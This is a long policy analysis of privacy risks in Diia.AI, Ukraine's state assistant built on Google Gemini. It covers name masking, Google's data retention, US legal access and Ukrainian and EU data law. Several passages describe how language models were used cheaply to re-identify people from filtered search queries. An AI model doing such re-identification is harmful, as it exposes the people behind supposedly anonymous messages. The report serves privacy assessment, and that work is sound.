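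Longer messages are riskier because they contain more details that the detector could miss. If a detector has recall *r* and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of *n* details is 1 − *r*ⁿ. With 98% recall, that is 2% for a message with one detail, about 6% for a message with three, such as a child's name, birth date and address, and 45% for a document with 30. This is one reason pii-guard did so much worse on documents than on short texts. In reality, misses tend to cluster, since bad typing can cause several in the same message.

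For comparison, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, calculated that a detector for the Google search data would need a recall of at least 88%, and preferably 97.6%. They thought current methods could reach the first figure but that the second would be harder. Ukraine's register of court decisions uses AI to anonymise rulings, but an operator checks each one before publication, according to OECD's *Personal Data Anonymisation Module in the Unified State Register of Court Decisions* (2025). Such a check could catch some of the errors a detector leaves, but nobody can do it for a live chat.

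### What masking leaves in place

Perfect detection would not make every message anonymous. Consider this invented request:

> My husband lost his leg in May while serving in the 999th brigade. We have four children and live in Verbivka. What payments can we claim?

The request contains no name or number that identifies the family. Masking software might replace the village's name, but it may well leave the injury, the month, the brigade and the four children. Each of these details fits many people, but together they might fit only one family, and a neighbour would recognise it immediately. Researchers call such details quasi-identifiers. Sánchez and colleagues cite an older finding that a birth date, sex and five-digit postcode can single out 87% of people in the United States.

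Diia has a good reason to leave these details in, because Gemini can't explain which payments the family can claim without knowing about the injury, the military service and the children. Detectors also score lower on indirect identifiers like these. Even people find them difficult to define. When two annotators marked the clinical texts by hand, their agreement was 0.85 for family details but only 0.61 for personal circumstances and 0.33 for social, economic and criminal history.

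### Can a language model work out who wrote a message?

Staab and colleagues, whom Beskorovainyi cites, showed that language models can infer personal traits from text that contains no explicit identifiers. The models can also search a large collection, with little effort, for the people who are easiest to identify. The two studies of Google's filtered search data tested how often these methods identify a real person.

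Sánchez and colleagues found 421,314 Spanish queries containing "my name is" or "my name". They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rank these by how rare the names were, then checked the top 100 against public sources and the province recorded with each query. They identified about a dozen people. In a further search for health-related queries, they identified a man who worked in national defence and had asked whether he had anxiety. Their experiments cost less than $50 in total.

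These queries still contained names, so the experiment mainly shows what can happen after a detector fails. Having millions of messages offers little protection to the few that a detector misses, because at the study's price of about $1 per 10,000 queries, Gemini could rank all 2 million portal messages for around $200. Only someone with access to the messages could do this.

Sánchez and colleagues could also compile a profile of a person without searching for names, by linking queries through their language and date. About 50 unique queries in Icelandic from Ireland in March 2026 all fell on the same day, so they probably came from one traveller. The queries mentioned a football manager, a particular health centre, a prescription drug and property.

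d'Entremont and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction. They chose 98,501 real people who had taken part in events such as conferences, and compiled profiles from public information about their jobs, home towns, hobbies and travel. They then looked for each person's searches in the filtered data, and Google checked the suspected matches. They found 0.094% of their targets, or about 93 people, at a cost of roughly three hours and €105 each. Starting from unusual details in a query and trying to find the person behind it, which is closer to what someone would do with a masked Diia message, had a low yield.

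Both results apply only partly to Diia.AI. The search data included each query's day and approximate location, and it covered months of searches by a large share of the population. Diia's servers stand between the user and Google, so they can forward a masked message without the user's location or a permanent identifier. If they included a permanent identifier, Google could link a person's requests over time. Linked searches allowed journalists to identify a woman in 2006, after AOL released about 20 million searches with user names replaced by pseudonyms.

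On the other hand, people tell a government service more about their lives than they put in a search. Searches in the Irish data averaged about 30 characters. Long accounts are more revealing, and *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) covers the re-identification of people from research interviews about their work. A plain request for a certificate would give a model very little information that could identify the person. The risk is greatest for people who describe an unusual situation, such as wounded soldiers or displaced families in small communities.

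### The cost of masking too much

The ministry could reduce these risks by masking more words, but the answers would get worse because many Ukrainian names are also ordinary words. The name *Nadiia* means hope, and the surname *Koval* means blacksmith. If someone asks how to register a business as a *koval* and Diia replaces the word with PERSON-1, the request sent to Gemini no longer includes the type of business.

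Weaker tools often mask too much. Nearly a quarter of the fragments Presidio masked in Beskorovainyi's Russian documents were not personal data. Some over-masking is deliberate. Baroud and colleagues marked every "today" and "tomorrow" for removal in case the timing helped identify a patient. That may be acceptable in a medical archive, but in a chat it could remove the deadline a user is asking about.

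Replacing a detail with a more general one is often a better compromise. A child's birth date could become "aged 9" and a village's name could become "a village in Poltava region", which might be enough for Gemini to explain the rules. The ministry hasn't said whether Diia does this.

Putting the details back can also go wrong. In Beskorovainyi's test, his tool restored only 94.6% of Russian name placeholders correctly. Most of the errors were wrong forms of a surname, such as *Kharitony* instead of *Kharitonov*. One of the two language models also invented 85 placeholders across 380 Russian answers, and the software had nothing to replace them with. Both models were small enough to run on a desktop computer, so Gemini may do better. These errors don't expose any data, but users would see them, and a wrong name in a reply about a certificate would be confusing.

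### Voice requests

A recording can identify a speaker even if the words contain nothing personal, because software can compare the voice with other recordings. The voice also gives clues to the speaker's age, sex and accent. Masking the transcript removes none of this from the recording. If the user's device or Diia's own servers convert the speech to text, Diia can mask the transcript and keep the recording away from outside companies. If an outside company converts it, that company receives the voice and every name and address the user says, before Diia has any text to mask.

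The ministry has not said which of these happens. It reported in *Voice AI in Diia* (2025) that Fedorov and the head of ElevenLabs had agreed in November 2025 to cooperate. The ministry said in its partnership announcement that the company's technology already voiced a chatbot version of Fedorov, which could also understand speech. ElevenLabs described the chatbot similarly. Neither made clear whether ElevenLabs converted the speech to text or only produced the spoken replies.

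When the portal added voice in July 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine credited ElevenLabs with converting text into speech. It did not say who converts users' speech into text, where the audio goes or whether anyone keeps it. In a column for 24 Канал on the same day, Koval wrote about speech recognition only that the system does it very well. She also wrote that people could already use voice in the app to check fines or get a child's birth certificate, although the ministry was still planning to add voice to the app in October.

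Speech synthesis can also expose personal data. The ministry says the assistant reads aloud the same response it shows on screen. By then Diia has restored the personal details, and the response may include information about the user's business or insurance record. If ElevenLabs produces the speech on its own servers, it receives this text unmasked, even if Gemini never does. Diia could avoid this by running the speech software inside its perimeter or leaving personal details out of the spoken version, but the ministry hasn't mentioned either.

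Voice input also makes masking harder. Speech recognition can misspell an unusual surname or write a phone number out in words, which makes both harder to detect. Users may have to say more personal details aloud as the service grows. In May, according to dev.ua, Borniakov gave "register my address" as an example of a future voice command, which would presumably require the user to say the address.

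## What does Google receive, keep and have to disclose?

Google receives the masked text of a request, along with any instructions, earlier messages and reference texts that Diia sends with it. Under its current terms for business customers, Google doesn't train models on this material without permission. By default, it caches some of the material for up to 24 hours, and it may keep suspicious requests for up to 90 days. The ministry can prevent most of this storage but hasn't said whether it has. US authorities can order Google to hand over data it holds in Europe, and what they would get depends on how much Google keeps and how well Diia's masking works.

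### What a call to Gemini contains

Each time Diia.AI uses Gemini, Diia's software sends Google a structured package of text and settings, known as an API call. The package normally has to include everything the model needs for its answer. The ministry has not published a sample call, so the table shows what one probably contains, based on the official accounts and how such calls usually work.

| Part of the call | Likely content | Basis | Possible personal data |
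|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The user's request after masking | Documented | Whatever masking misses |
| Conversation so far | Earlier messages and replies, also masked | Inferred | Whatever masking missed earlier |
| Instructions | The ministry's rules on tone, permitted topics and refusals | Inferred | None |
| Retrieved texts | Descriptions of government services | Documented in outline | None, if the texts are public |
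| List of services | Names of services and the parameters they need | Documented for the portal | None |
| Technical data | Time, the ministry's account and credentials, the calling server's network address | Inferred | None, if the call comes from Diia's servers |

If Diia resends the conversation with each new message (second row), a surname that the masking software misses in the first message goes to Google again with the second and the third.

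The calls to Google probably come from Diia's servers, not from the citizen's phone. The masking that Digital State UA and dev.ua described implies that requests pass through another system before reaching Google, as does the ministry's gateway. If the app called Google directly, the ministry would also have to put its credentials in an app that anyone can download and take apart. This is an inference, because no official has said whose network address Google sees.

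If this is right, Google sees one customer, the ministry, sending a very large number of requests. It has no separate account for each citizen and doesn't learn the phone's IP address or location from the call. Android phones also connect to Google separately from Gemini calls, for notifications among other things.

### The business terms and training

Google renamed Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026). Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) still used the new name on 23 November. The ministry's May announcement used the old name, but the current terms use the new one.

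Google Cloud promises in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* not to train or fine-tune any AI model on a customer's data without the customer's prior permission or instruction. This covers all the models that Google manages on the platform, including those it has not fully released. The ministry could still instruct Google to fine-tune the ministry's own version of Gemini on users' messages. Whether personal data ends up in a model forever, which is the main worry of Ukraine's European partners, therefore depends more on the ministry's choices than on Google's defaults.

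### What Google keeps by default

Google caches data from Gemini calls to speed up later ones. When a model reads a text, it computes intermediate numbers that it can reuse if the next call begins with the same text. This suits an assistant like Diia.AI, whose calls probably all begin with the same long instructions. But the cache can also include the citizen's message, which differs from call to call.

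Google Cloud uses two kinds of cache, both on by default for the models that support them. The first holds inputs, outputs and derived data in working memory. When that fills up, Google encrypts the model's intermediate calculations and writes them to the second, which is in durable storage. Google deletes the data in both caches within 24 hours, never serves one customer's cached data to another and doesn't train on it. The intermediate calculations aren't readable text, but treating them as anonymous would be unwise because they are derived from the text.

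The other main reason Google stores data is to catch abuse. Automated classifiers check requests, and if they detect suspicious activity, Google may log the prompts for up to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. Authorised employees may read the logged prompts, which Google keeps in the region the customer chose and doesn't use for training.

Diia.AI is more likely than most business software to trigger Google's classifiers, because so many of its users have tried to break it. Diia's own guardrail should stop many of those attempts, but any that get through are the kind of text the classifiers are designed to detect. Innocent requests might also trigger them. For example, a filter that doesn't take Ukrainian law into account could flag a veteran's question about how to register a weapon.

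Several optional features also store data, and they matter only if the ministry uses them:

| Feature | Default | How long Google keeps the data | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching in memory | On | Up to 24 hours | Turn off all caching |
| Durable caching | On, for supported models | Up to 24 hours | Turn off durable caching or all caching |
| Abuse logging | Applies to customers on the standard terms | Up to 90 days, for suspicious prompts | Request an exception or have a master agreement |
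| Stored conversations (Interactions API) | On when a developer uses this interface | Not stated | Set storage to "false" in each call |
| Request and response logging | Off | In the customer's own database on Google Cloud | Leave it off |
| Resuming live voice or video sessions | Off | Up to 24 hours | Leave it off |
| Answers based on Google Search | Only if the customer uses it | Up to 3 days | Use the enterprise version of web search |
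| Answers based on Google Maps | Only if the customer uses it | 30 days | Don't use it |

Diia.AI answers from its own collection of service descriptions, so it probably doesn't need Google Search or Maps. Logging is a more realistic concern. The ministry's guidance on AI agents recommends logging every request and response. If its engineers did this with Google's built-in feature, the full record would stay in a database on Google's cloud until they deleted it. They could avoid this by keeping the logs on Diia's servers. If Gemini converts users' speech to text for the voice feature, Google would also receive the audio.

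The ministry can turn off caching with a command from an administrator's account. If it has done that, avoided the optional storage features and obtained an exemption from abuse logging, Google keeps none of the text after answering, which Google calls zero data retention. If the ministry left the defaults in place, its February 2026 claim that the model "does not store user data" was true only in the sense that answering a question doesn't change the model's parameters. With those defaults, the systems around the model store data for a while. These are Google's terms from the second half of 2026, and the defaults may have been different in February.

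The terms also depend on the model. For some models that Google designates as "Advanced AI", it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and customers may be unable to opt out. The models that Google Cloud lists are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so this doesn't affect Diia.AI while it uses Gemini. But switching to another model on the same platform could change how users' messages are handled, even if nothing else in Diia.AI changed.

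### How the consumer app differs

Google treats chats in its consumer Gemini app differently. The app comes under Google's general privacy policy, which the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) supplements. *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Google announced it would keep temporary chats, and chats by people who had turned off their history, for about two months instead of 72 hours. Google was also separating the setting for chat history from the one for AI training. An older rule, from March 2025, let Google keep conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, even if the user deleted them (Google, 2025).

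| | Consumer Gemini app | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on training | The user, through a setting | The customer, here the ministry |
| Shortest standard storage | About two months for temporary chats | None, if the customer meets the conditions for zero retention |
| Human review | Reviewed chats kept for up to three years under the 2025 rules | Suspicious prompts kept for up to 90 days, with some customers exempt |

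If the ministry meant this app by "public Gemini model", its May 2026 statement is almost certainly true, but it doesn't cover what the business platform receives.

### Servers in the European Union

Kyslyi told Reuters in July that Diia.AI reaches Gemini through servers in the EU. No other official is known to have given the location. Customers choose where Google processes their requests by selecting an endpoint, the network address their software sends requests to. Google Cloud keeps the durable cache in the chosen location if the endpoint is regional or multi-regional, but any region may serve a request sent to the global endpoint and hold its cached data.

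Kyslyi's statement is consistent with an EU endpoint, but the ministry hasn't published which endpoint Diia uses. This matters because a connection could enter Google's network in Europe and still reach a model running elsewhere. An auditor could quickly find out which endpoint Diia uses by checking the address in its code.

In June, Kyslyi told 24 Канал that data should stay in Ukraine, both personal data "and any other". Even with an EU endpoint, the arrangement doesn't meet that standard, because masked requests are at least "other" data and they leave the country every time someone uses the assistant.

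### Free tokens and an unpublished contract

Google charges for Gemini by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. According to Marchandon and Lo Nostro, Kyslyi said that Google supplies Diia.AI's tokens to the state for free. This fits the ministry's statement in May that the project had started on cloud resources granted by Google.

Google AI Studio, a platform for developers to try out Google's models, has had a free tier under which Google may use what people submit to improve its products. Google has exempted users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain from that rule, but not those in Ukraine. If Diia.AI's tokens came from this tier, the ministry's promises about training would be in doubt.

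Google's promise not to train on customer data probably applies to Diia.AI, even if a grant covers the bill. The promise covers the managed models on Vertex AI and does not mention price. In March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation described AI Studio as a place for testing models and Vertex AI as the platform where it deploys them for users. A grant on Vertex AI would normally work as credit against the bill for an ordinary business account.

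Whether a customer is subject to Google's abuse logging depends more on the type of contract than on the price. Customers on Google's standard online terms are subject to it unless Google grants them an exception, while those with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separately signed contract, are exempt by default. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* also exempted customers on the standard terms if they paid by invoice. The current version has no such exemption, so these customers could have lost their protection without changing their contract or how they paid. A ministry using free credits may never have qualified for the invoice exemption.

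Neither Google nor the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine is known to have published a contract or memorandum between them. The ministry announced "a new stage of cooperation" with Google in October 2025 but gave no terms. They were still negotiating support terms in May 2026 and published no agreement after meeting that month. Компьютерное Обозрение reported that the ministry was calculating how many servers it needed for peak loads. Technical tests were to show how to divide the data between Ukraine's servers and outside clouds, so the share that Google receives may change.

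The arrangement is also harder to scrutinise because the service is free. When a Ukrainian ministry buys a service, the purchase normally leaves a public record in Prozorro, the state procurement system, but a donation doesn't have to. Outsiders therefore can't check which terms the ministry accepted, who can change them, or whether Google must tell the ministry when a government asks for the ministry's data.

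### How US law reaches data in Europe

The two most relevant US laws are the CLOUD Act, which is mainly for criminal investigations, and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which is for intelligence.

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The Act requires American providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Using an EU endpoint therefore doesn't exempt the data from disclosure. A contract with one of Google's European subsidiaries wouldn't either, if the American parent can obtain the data from the subsidiary.

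US investigators generally need a warrant to get the content of communications, so the act does not give them open access to the servers. To issue a warrant, a judge must find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. The act also created a way for providers to challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has signed an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed one, but Ukraine is not known to have. In other cases, Google can ask a court to weigh the conflict under older legal principles, but the result is less certain.

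US prosecutors would usually have better options. Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises them to seek an organisation's data from the organisation itself where practical. The United States and Ukraine also have a legal assistance treaty, so American investigators could ask Kyiv for a suspect's actual records, which would be far more useful than masked chat messages.

Section 702 is the more serious concern because it doesn't require suspicion of a crime. It lets US agencies target foreigners outside the United States, including foreign ministries and individual Ukrainians, to collect foreign intelligence, and compel American providers to help. A special court approves the general categories and procedures each year but not the individual targets. The provider usually has to keep the demand secret.

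In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 until 20 April 2026, so its current status depends on what Congress has passed since. A lapse would not have stopped collection immediately, because the law lets agencies continue under existing court approvals until they expire. Ukraine would be prudent to plan as though the power, or something like it, will remain available.

### How much Google's safeguards help

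Google usually responds to concerns about government access in three ways. It says it reviews each demand, challenges those that are too broad, refers authorities to the customer where possible and notifies the customer unless the law forbids it. It publishes statistics on the demands it receives. It also lets business customers control the keys that encrypt their stored data, and some can keep the keys outside Google.

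Customer-managed encryption keys would help Diia.AI least. Google Cloud doesn't support them for durable caching or use them for abuse logs, the two places where Google is most likely to store Diia.AI's text. They also can't protect a message while Gemini is processing it, because the model needs readable text. They could protect data that the ministry deliberately stores on Google's cloud, such as its own request logs.

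The promise to challenge orders is more useful, but mainly for criminal warrants, which Google can contest in open court or discuss with the customer once any secrecy order ends. For intelligence demands, the ministry would have to trust a process it can't see. Published statistics don't show enough to check that process, because US law allows companies to report national security demands only in broad ranges of accounts or customers. An order covering all of Diia.AI's traffic could appear as a single account within a range of several hundred.

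### What an order could yield

If masking works, US authorities would have difficulty finding a particular person. Google has no account in that person's name, and a search for the name would find nothing. The lookup table that connects PERSON-1 with a real citizen should be on Diia's servers in Ukraine, where an order to Google can't reach it. Investigators would get anonymous-looking questions about certificates, fines and benefits, though an unusual story might still identify its author.

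Masking does not hide overall patterns. Even if every name were missing, an agency that could read all the requests might see a sudden rise in questions about disability payments or moving out of one region, which would reveal something about the war.

If masking fails, the amount of exposed data depends on how long Google keeps it. The portal received about 2 million messages in roughly its first nine months, or about 7,400 a day. If, as assumed earlier, 10% of messages contain an identifier and masking misses 1% to 5% of these, 7 to 37 messages a day would reach Google with an identifier visible. The app has many more users, so the total is probably higher.

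| What authorities obtain | If masking works | If masking fails at the assumed rates |
|---|---|---|
| One day of cached portal data | About 7,400 messages without identifiers | 7 to 37 messages with an identifier |
| Abuse logs from up to 90 days | Suspicious prompts without identifiers | Identifiers in some of those prompts |
| A year of portal traffic, collected as it arrives | About 2.7 million messages without identifiers | About 2,700 to 13,500 messages with an identifier |

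The first row is close to a worst case for stored data, because Google may not be able to turn its cache back into readable messages and most of the data would disappear before a court issued a warrant. US investigators can ask a provider to preserve existing records while they apply for a warrant, but the request doesn't oblige the provider to save future messages.

The last row describes the most serious possibility, although there is no public evidence that it has happened. Under section 702, agencies can require a provider to hand over a target's communications as they arrive. If the target were the ministry's account, this could include citizens' messages. Turning off caching and logging would reduce what a warrant for stored data could produce, but it would do little to protect messages collected as they arrive. Personal details would be protected from that collection only if they were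 left out of the call to Gemini.

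## What do Ukrainian and European data protection rules require?

Ukrainian law allows the ministry to process citizens' data to provide services, but it restricts who else may handle that data, and Google may not qualify. Using Gemini could therefore be unlawful if personal data reached the model, so masking matters legally as well as technically. Under the EU's test, a masked request is still personal data for the ministry but usually not for Google, unless the masking misses something or the situation described reveals who the person is. Enforcement is weak because the main Ukrainian law dates from 2010, its replacement has been in parliament since 2022, and the supervisor cannot impose fines.

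### What the 2010 law asks of the ministry

Ukraine's Law on Personal Data Protection covers information about anyone who is identified or can be precisely identified, according to *Data Protection in Ukraine*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. The ministry is presumably the controller for chats with Diia.AI.

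A controller needs a legal ground to process personal data, such as the person's consent or a legal power to do so for its official functions. The rules are stricter for data about health, political views, criminal convictions and a few other subjects, which the controller can process only with unambiguous consent or under a specific exemption. People will bring up these subjects in a chat without being asked. For example, a veteran who asks about disability payments is giving the ministry health data, so any consent wording that users accept before the chat should cover these kinds of data.

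The ministry must also tell people what data it collects, why, and to whom it transfers the data. If it relies on a legal power instead of consent, it has 30 working days to tell them. People can ask which third parties receive their data, and they are entitled to a reply within 30 calendar days on whether a controller is processing it. A single user could therefore get an official answer about what Google receives by sending a written request, at almost no cost.

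Processing some kinds of personal data, including data on health, location and administrative liability, also requires a notice to the Ombudsman, the parliamentary human rights commissioner, who supervises data protection. Traffic fines are a form of administrative liability, so the app's fines service appears to require a notice. A notice must name processors and describe transfers abroad, and the Ombudsman publishes information about the notices online. There is no known notice for Diia.AI.

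### Can Google be the ministry's processor?

A controller can hire a processor under a written contract that limits what the processor may do with the data. DLA Piper adds that the controller may transfer data to a processor only with the person's consent.

State bodies face a further restriction on who may process their data. Article 4 of the *Law of Ukraine On Protection of Personal Data*, in an English translation by the Ukrainian legal organisation CEDEM, allows the processor to be a legal entity "in the sphere of administration of such body". This most naturally means a state enterprise that the ministry manages, which Google is not. The translation predates later amendments, so parliament may have relaxed the rule. If the rule is still in force, a standard data processing agreement with Google would not be enough to make transferring readable personal data lawful.

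This may be partly why the ministry insists that no personal data reaches Gemini. Google DeepMind may also have been referring to this when it wrote that Ukrainian law requires AI in public services to run in closed infrastructure. The ministry could argue that a later law on cloud services permits the arrangement, or that users consent to Google receiving their data as a third party. It is not known to have made either argument in public.

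The rules on transfers abroad are easier to meet. Ukrainian law treats the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as providing adequate protection, along with countries that have signed the Council of Europe's Convention 108. The EU servers that Kyslyi described would qualify. DLA Piper also includes countries whose financial regulators have signed an international cooperation agreement. American regulators have signed it, so this rule may not exclude the United States. The ministry would still need a legal ground for the transfer, such as consent or protecting a public interest.

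### Convention 108 and the Ombudsman

Convention 108 is a 1981 treaty on the automated processing of personal data. Ukraine ratified it in July 2010, together with a protocol on supervisory authorities and data transfers abroad. The treaty requires fair and lawful processing for specified purposes, appropriate security, and special safeguards for sensitive data such as health records. It binds Ukraine whether or not the country joins the EU. It sets general principles and has no specific rules on language models or masked text.

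The protocol calls for a completely independent supervisor that can investigate and intervene. Ukraine gave the job to the Ombudsman. Yuliia Derkachenko, the Ombudsman's representative for information rights, said in May 2026 that supervision was not a natural role for the office, as ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency* (2026) reported.

The Ombudsman can inspect organisations and order them to fix violations, but only a court can impose a fine. In October, ZMINA's *Ukraine lacks independent regulator for personal data protection, shadow report concludes* (2026) gave the results for 2025, from a report by a coalition of civil society groups:

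| Ombudsman's data protection work in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Appeals received | 2,262 |
| Appeals about unlawful processing | 1,422 |
| Inspections | 98 |
| Orders to fix violations | 75 |
| Administrative offence cases opened | 0 |
| Violations entered in the register of criminal investigations | 35 |

Even a successful case would cost the offender little. The highest Ukrainian administrative fine that DLA Piper lists is €383, for ignoring the Ombudsman's orders or for security failures that expose data. Failing to notify the Ombudsman of risky processing carries a fine of up to €153. The GDPR allows fines on companies of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although EU countries can exempt their public bodies.

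The Ombudsman's workload is also growing. The office received 1,903 privacy complaints from January to mid-August 2026, according to УНН's *1903 звернення про порушення права на приватність надійшло цього року* (2026). At that rate, the year's total would be about 3,000, up from 2,254 in 2025. The people at risk included relatives of prisoners of war and people displaced by the fighting.

### Draft law 8153 and the missing regulator

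Draft law 8153 would replace the 2010 law with rules close to the GDPR. Members of parliament registered it in October 2022, and it passed its first reading on 20 November 2024. In December 2025 a committee of Ukraine's parliament proposed a special procedure to prepare it for the second reading (Verkhovna Rada, 2025). By June 2026 the working group meant to finalise the text had not yet met. No second-reading vote is known to have taken place since.

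A separate bill, No. 6177 of 2021, would create the independent regulator, a national commission for personal data and access to public information. The government's plan for joining the EU calls for the commission to be operating by the end of 2026. At the end of October, ZMINA reported that the bill had not advanced in five years, so the government will almost certainly miss that date.

| Matter | Current law | Proposed change |
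|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The Ombudsman | An independent commission, under bill 6177 |
| Fines | Up to €383, imposed by a court | Effective, proportionate and deterrent fines |
| Data breaches | No general deadline for reporting | Notice to the supervisor within 72 hours |
| Data protection officers | Required for risky processing | Required in state bodies |
| Individual rights | Access, correction, objection and protection from automated decisions | More detailed rights, including erasure and data portability |

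Most of the changes in the table come from *No one will be able to approach you with a camera* (2026), an account of draft 8153 on the legal news site SUD.UA. It does not mention impact assessments. The GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, so a Ukrainian law that matched it would need the same rule. For Diia.AI, the ministry would have to describe the data flows, judge whether they are necessary, and record the risks and the measures against them. If the ministry published the assessment or a regulator read it, this would answer many of the open questions about masking, logs and voice.

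The EU has made these reforms part of Ukraine's accession talks. In its *European Union Common Position* (2026), dated 12 June, the Council of the EU found Ukrainian data protection law "not fully aligned" with the EU's and urged Ukraine to adopt both bills quickly. Ukrainian human rights groups put bill 8153 first on a list of ten priority bills that ZMINA published. The Ombudsman's office also backed it in *Реформування системи захисту персональних даних* (2025), saying it meets GDPR standards. The obstacles may be practical. Ihor Rozkladai of CEDEM warned that the regulator would need a lot of funding, and Tetiana Avdieieva of the Digital Security Lab, a digital rights group, asked where Ukraine would find experts who know both European law and the technology.

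### State data in foreign clouds

Parliament passed the law *Про хмарні послуги* ("On Cloud Services") on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. It applies to state bodies as well as businesses and took effect on 16 September 2022, according to the ministry's regulatory impact analysis. In a notice on the day of the vote, the Ombudsman's office objected that the law left the protection of personal data in the cloud unregulated, merely referring back to the 2010 law, which doesn't take account of how clouds work. This weakens any argument that the cloud law gave ministries a new freedom to use foreign processors.

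The war then changed the rules on where state data can be stored. In March 2022 the government's resolution No. 263 allowed ministries to place state information resources and public registers in clouds and data centres abroad while martial law lasts. Parliament also passed a supporting law which, according to its announcement, lets state bodies use cloud servers abroad to keep their systems and registers working. The law, amended in July 2023, also defines backup copies of state data.

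The permission probably still applies. Martial law was in force in June 2026, when the EU's negotiating position referred to it, and no repeal of the resolution is known. But the permission was meant to keep registers running under missile attack, and sending citizens' questions to a foreign AI model is a different use. It also covers only where the state may keep its data, so it doesn't remove the need for a legal ground or change who can be a processor.

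Since then the government has added peacetime-style rules. A resolution of 11 February 2025 set requirements for cloud providers and introduced a catalogue of services and a model contract, according to CEE Legal Matters' *New Regulation of Cloud and Data Center Services in Ukraine*. The resolution includes a procedure for services that process either state information resources or restricted information that the law requires the state to protect. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine has not said whether its use of Vertex AI follows this procedure. The ministry has also consulted the public on a bill to amend the cloud rules. Its draft policy, *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*, cites strikes on data centres, cyberattacks and power shortages as threats that cloud policy has to address.

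### Are chat requests state information resources?

Ukrainian law defines state information resources roughly as systematised information that is accessible through information technology and that state bodies have the right to own, use or control. A state register clearly meets this definition, but a single sentence typed into a chat probably doesn't, because nobody has systematised it. The saved conversation histories on the Diia portal are harder to classify, because Diia organises them by user and makes them available through a state system.

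The 2025 procedure also covers restricted information. Ukrainian law generally treats personal data as confidential, so a message with a citizen's name and address could fall under the procedure even if it isn't a state information resource. If masking removes everything that could identify the person, this ground no longer applies. Whether the cloud rules apply to an individual request may therefore depend on whether the masked text is still personal data, as it does for the data protection rules.

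### What the EU court decided in EDPS v SRB

Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remains personal data for whoever holds the key. It was less clear whether the data is also personal for a recipient without the key, a question the EU Court of Justice addressed in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025.

The case began when a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the SRB could match to a person. The SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte might receive their comments, and some complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions.

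The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. The EDPS argued that the comments were personal data for Deloitte too, because the information needed to identify who wrote them still existed. A lower court sided with the SRB in 2023. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back, but it didn't fully accept the EDPS's view either.

The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so the comments concerned the people who wrote them even without names. Whether those people were identifiable depended on who held the data. Pseudonymised data can fall outside the definition of personal data for a recipient who cannot undo the pseudonymisation or identify people in another way, such as by comparing the data with other information. Whether people are identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use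 to identify them, taking into account cost, time, technology and legal barriers.

The court, however, judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's point of view, because that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments. The SRB knew who had written them, so it had to tell those people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The court was interpreting the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way the GDPR does. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar approach to the GDPR.

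### The result for the ministry and for Google

Masking changes very little for the ministry because users log in, so Diia can link every message to a person even without a lookup table. The ministry therefore needs a legal ground for the whole process, and must keep the data secure and respect users' rights throughout. On the court's reasoning, it must also tell users that Google receives their masked requests. Press releases about Gemini aren't an adequate substitute for a notice at the start of a chat.

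For Google, the answer varies from one message to the next:

| What Google receives | Personal data for Google? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I need a residence certificate for PERSON-1" | Probably not | Google has neither the lookup table nor the user's identity |
| The same request with a surname that masking missed | Yes, if the surname and context point to someone | Google can read the name |
| A wounded soldier's brigade, month of injury and four children | Uncertain | Together the details might fit one family |
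| A recording of the user's voice, if Google converts it to text | Probably | The voice and spoken details can identify the user |

Google is an unusual recipient because it has so much data from other sources. It runs a search engine, an email service and the Android operating system, so in theory it could match an unusual request with a search made from a phone a minute earlier. Deloitte could not easily have compared the comments it received with the commenters' web searches. However, the court's test doesn't count every theoretical possibility. Google's business terms generally limit its use of customer data to what the customer instructs, and trying to identify who wrote masked requests would be a serious breach. A strong contract therefore supports the argument that the data is anonymous for Google, but the ministry has not published one.

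The ruling may also not apply to Google. The court discussed Deloitte as a recipient of the data, while Google answers requests on the ministry's behalf. If a processor acts only as an extension of the controller, a regulator could argue that the controller's knowledge should count. The judgment doesn't clearly settle this.

The ministry could not rely on a favourable result for every message anyway, because masking will sometimes miss an identifier. In the EU, a cautious controller would sign a data processing agreement to cover these failures. In Ukraine, the old wording of article 4 may prevent the ministry from using Google as a processor, in which case no obvious legal arrangement would cover them.

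Ukrainian law has no detailed rule for pseudonymised data. It defines depersonalisation, in CEDEM's translation, as removing information that allows someone to identify a person "directly or indirectly". Replacing a soldier's name with PERSON-1 may not meet that standard if the text still includes the soldier's brigade and injury.

### When the GDPR applies directly

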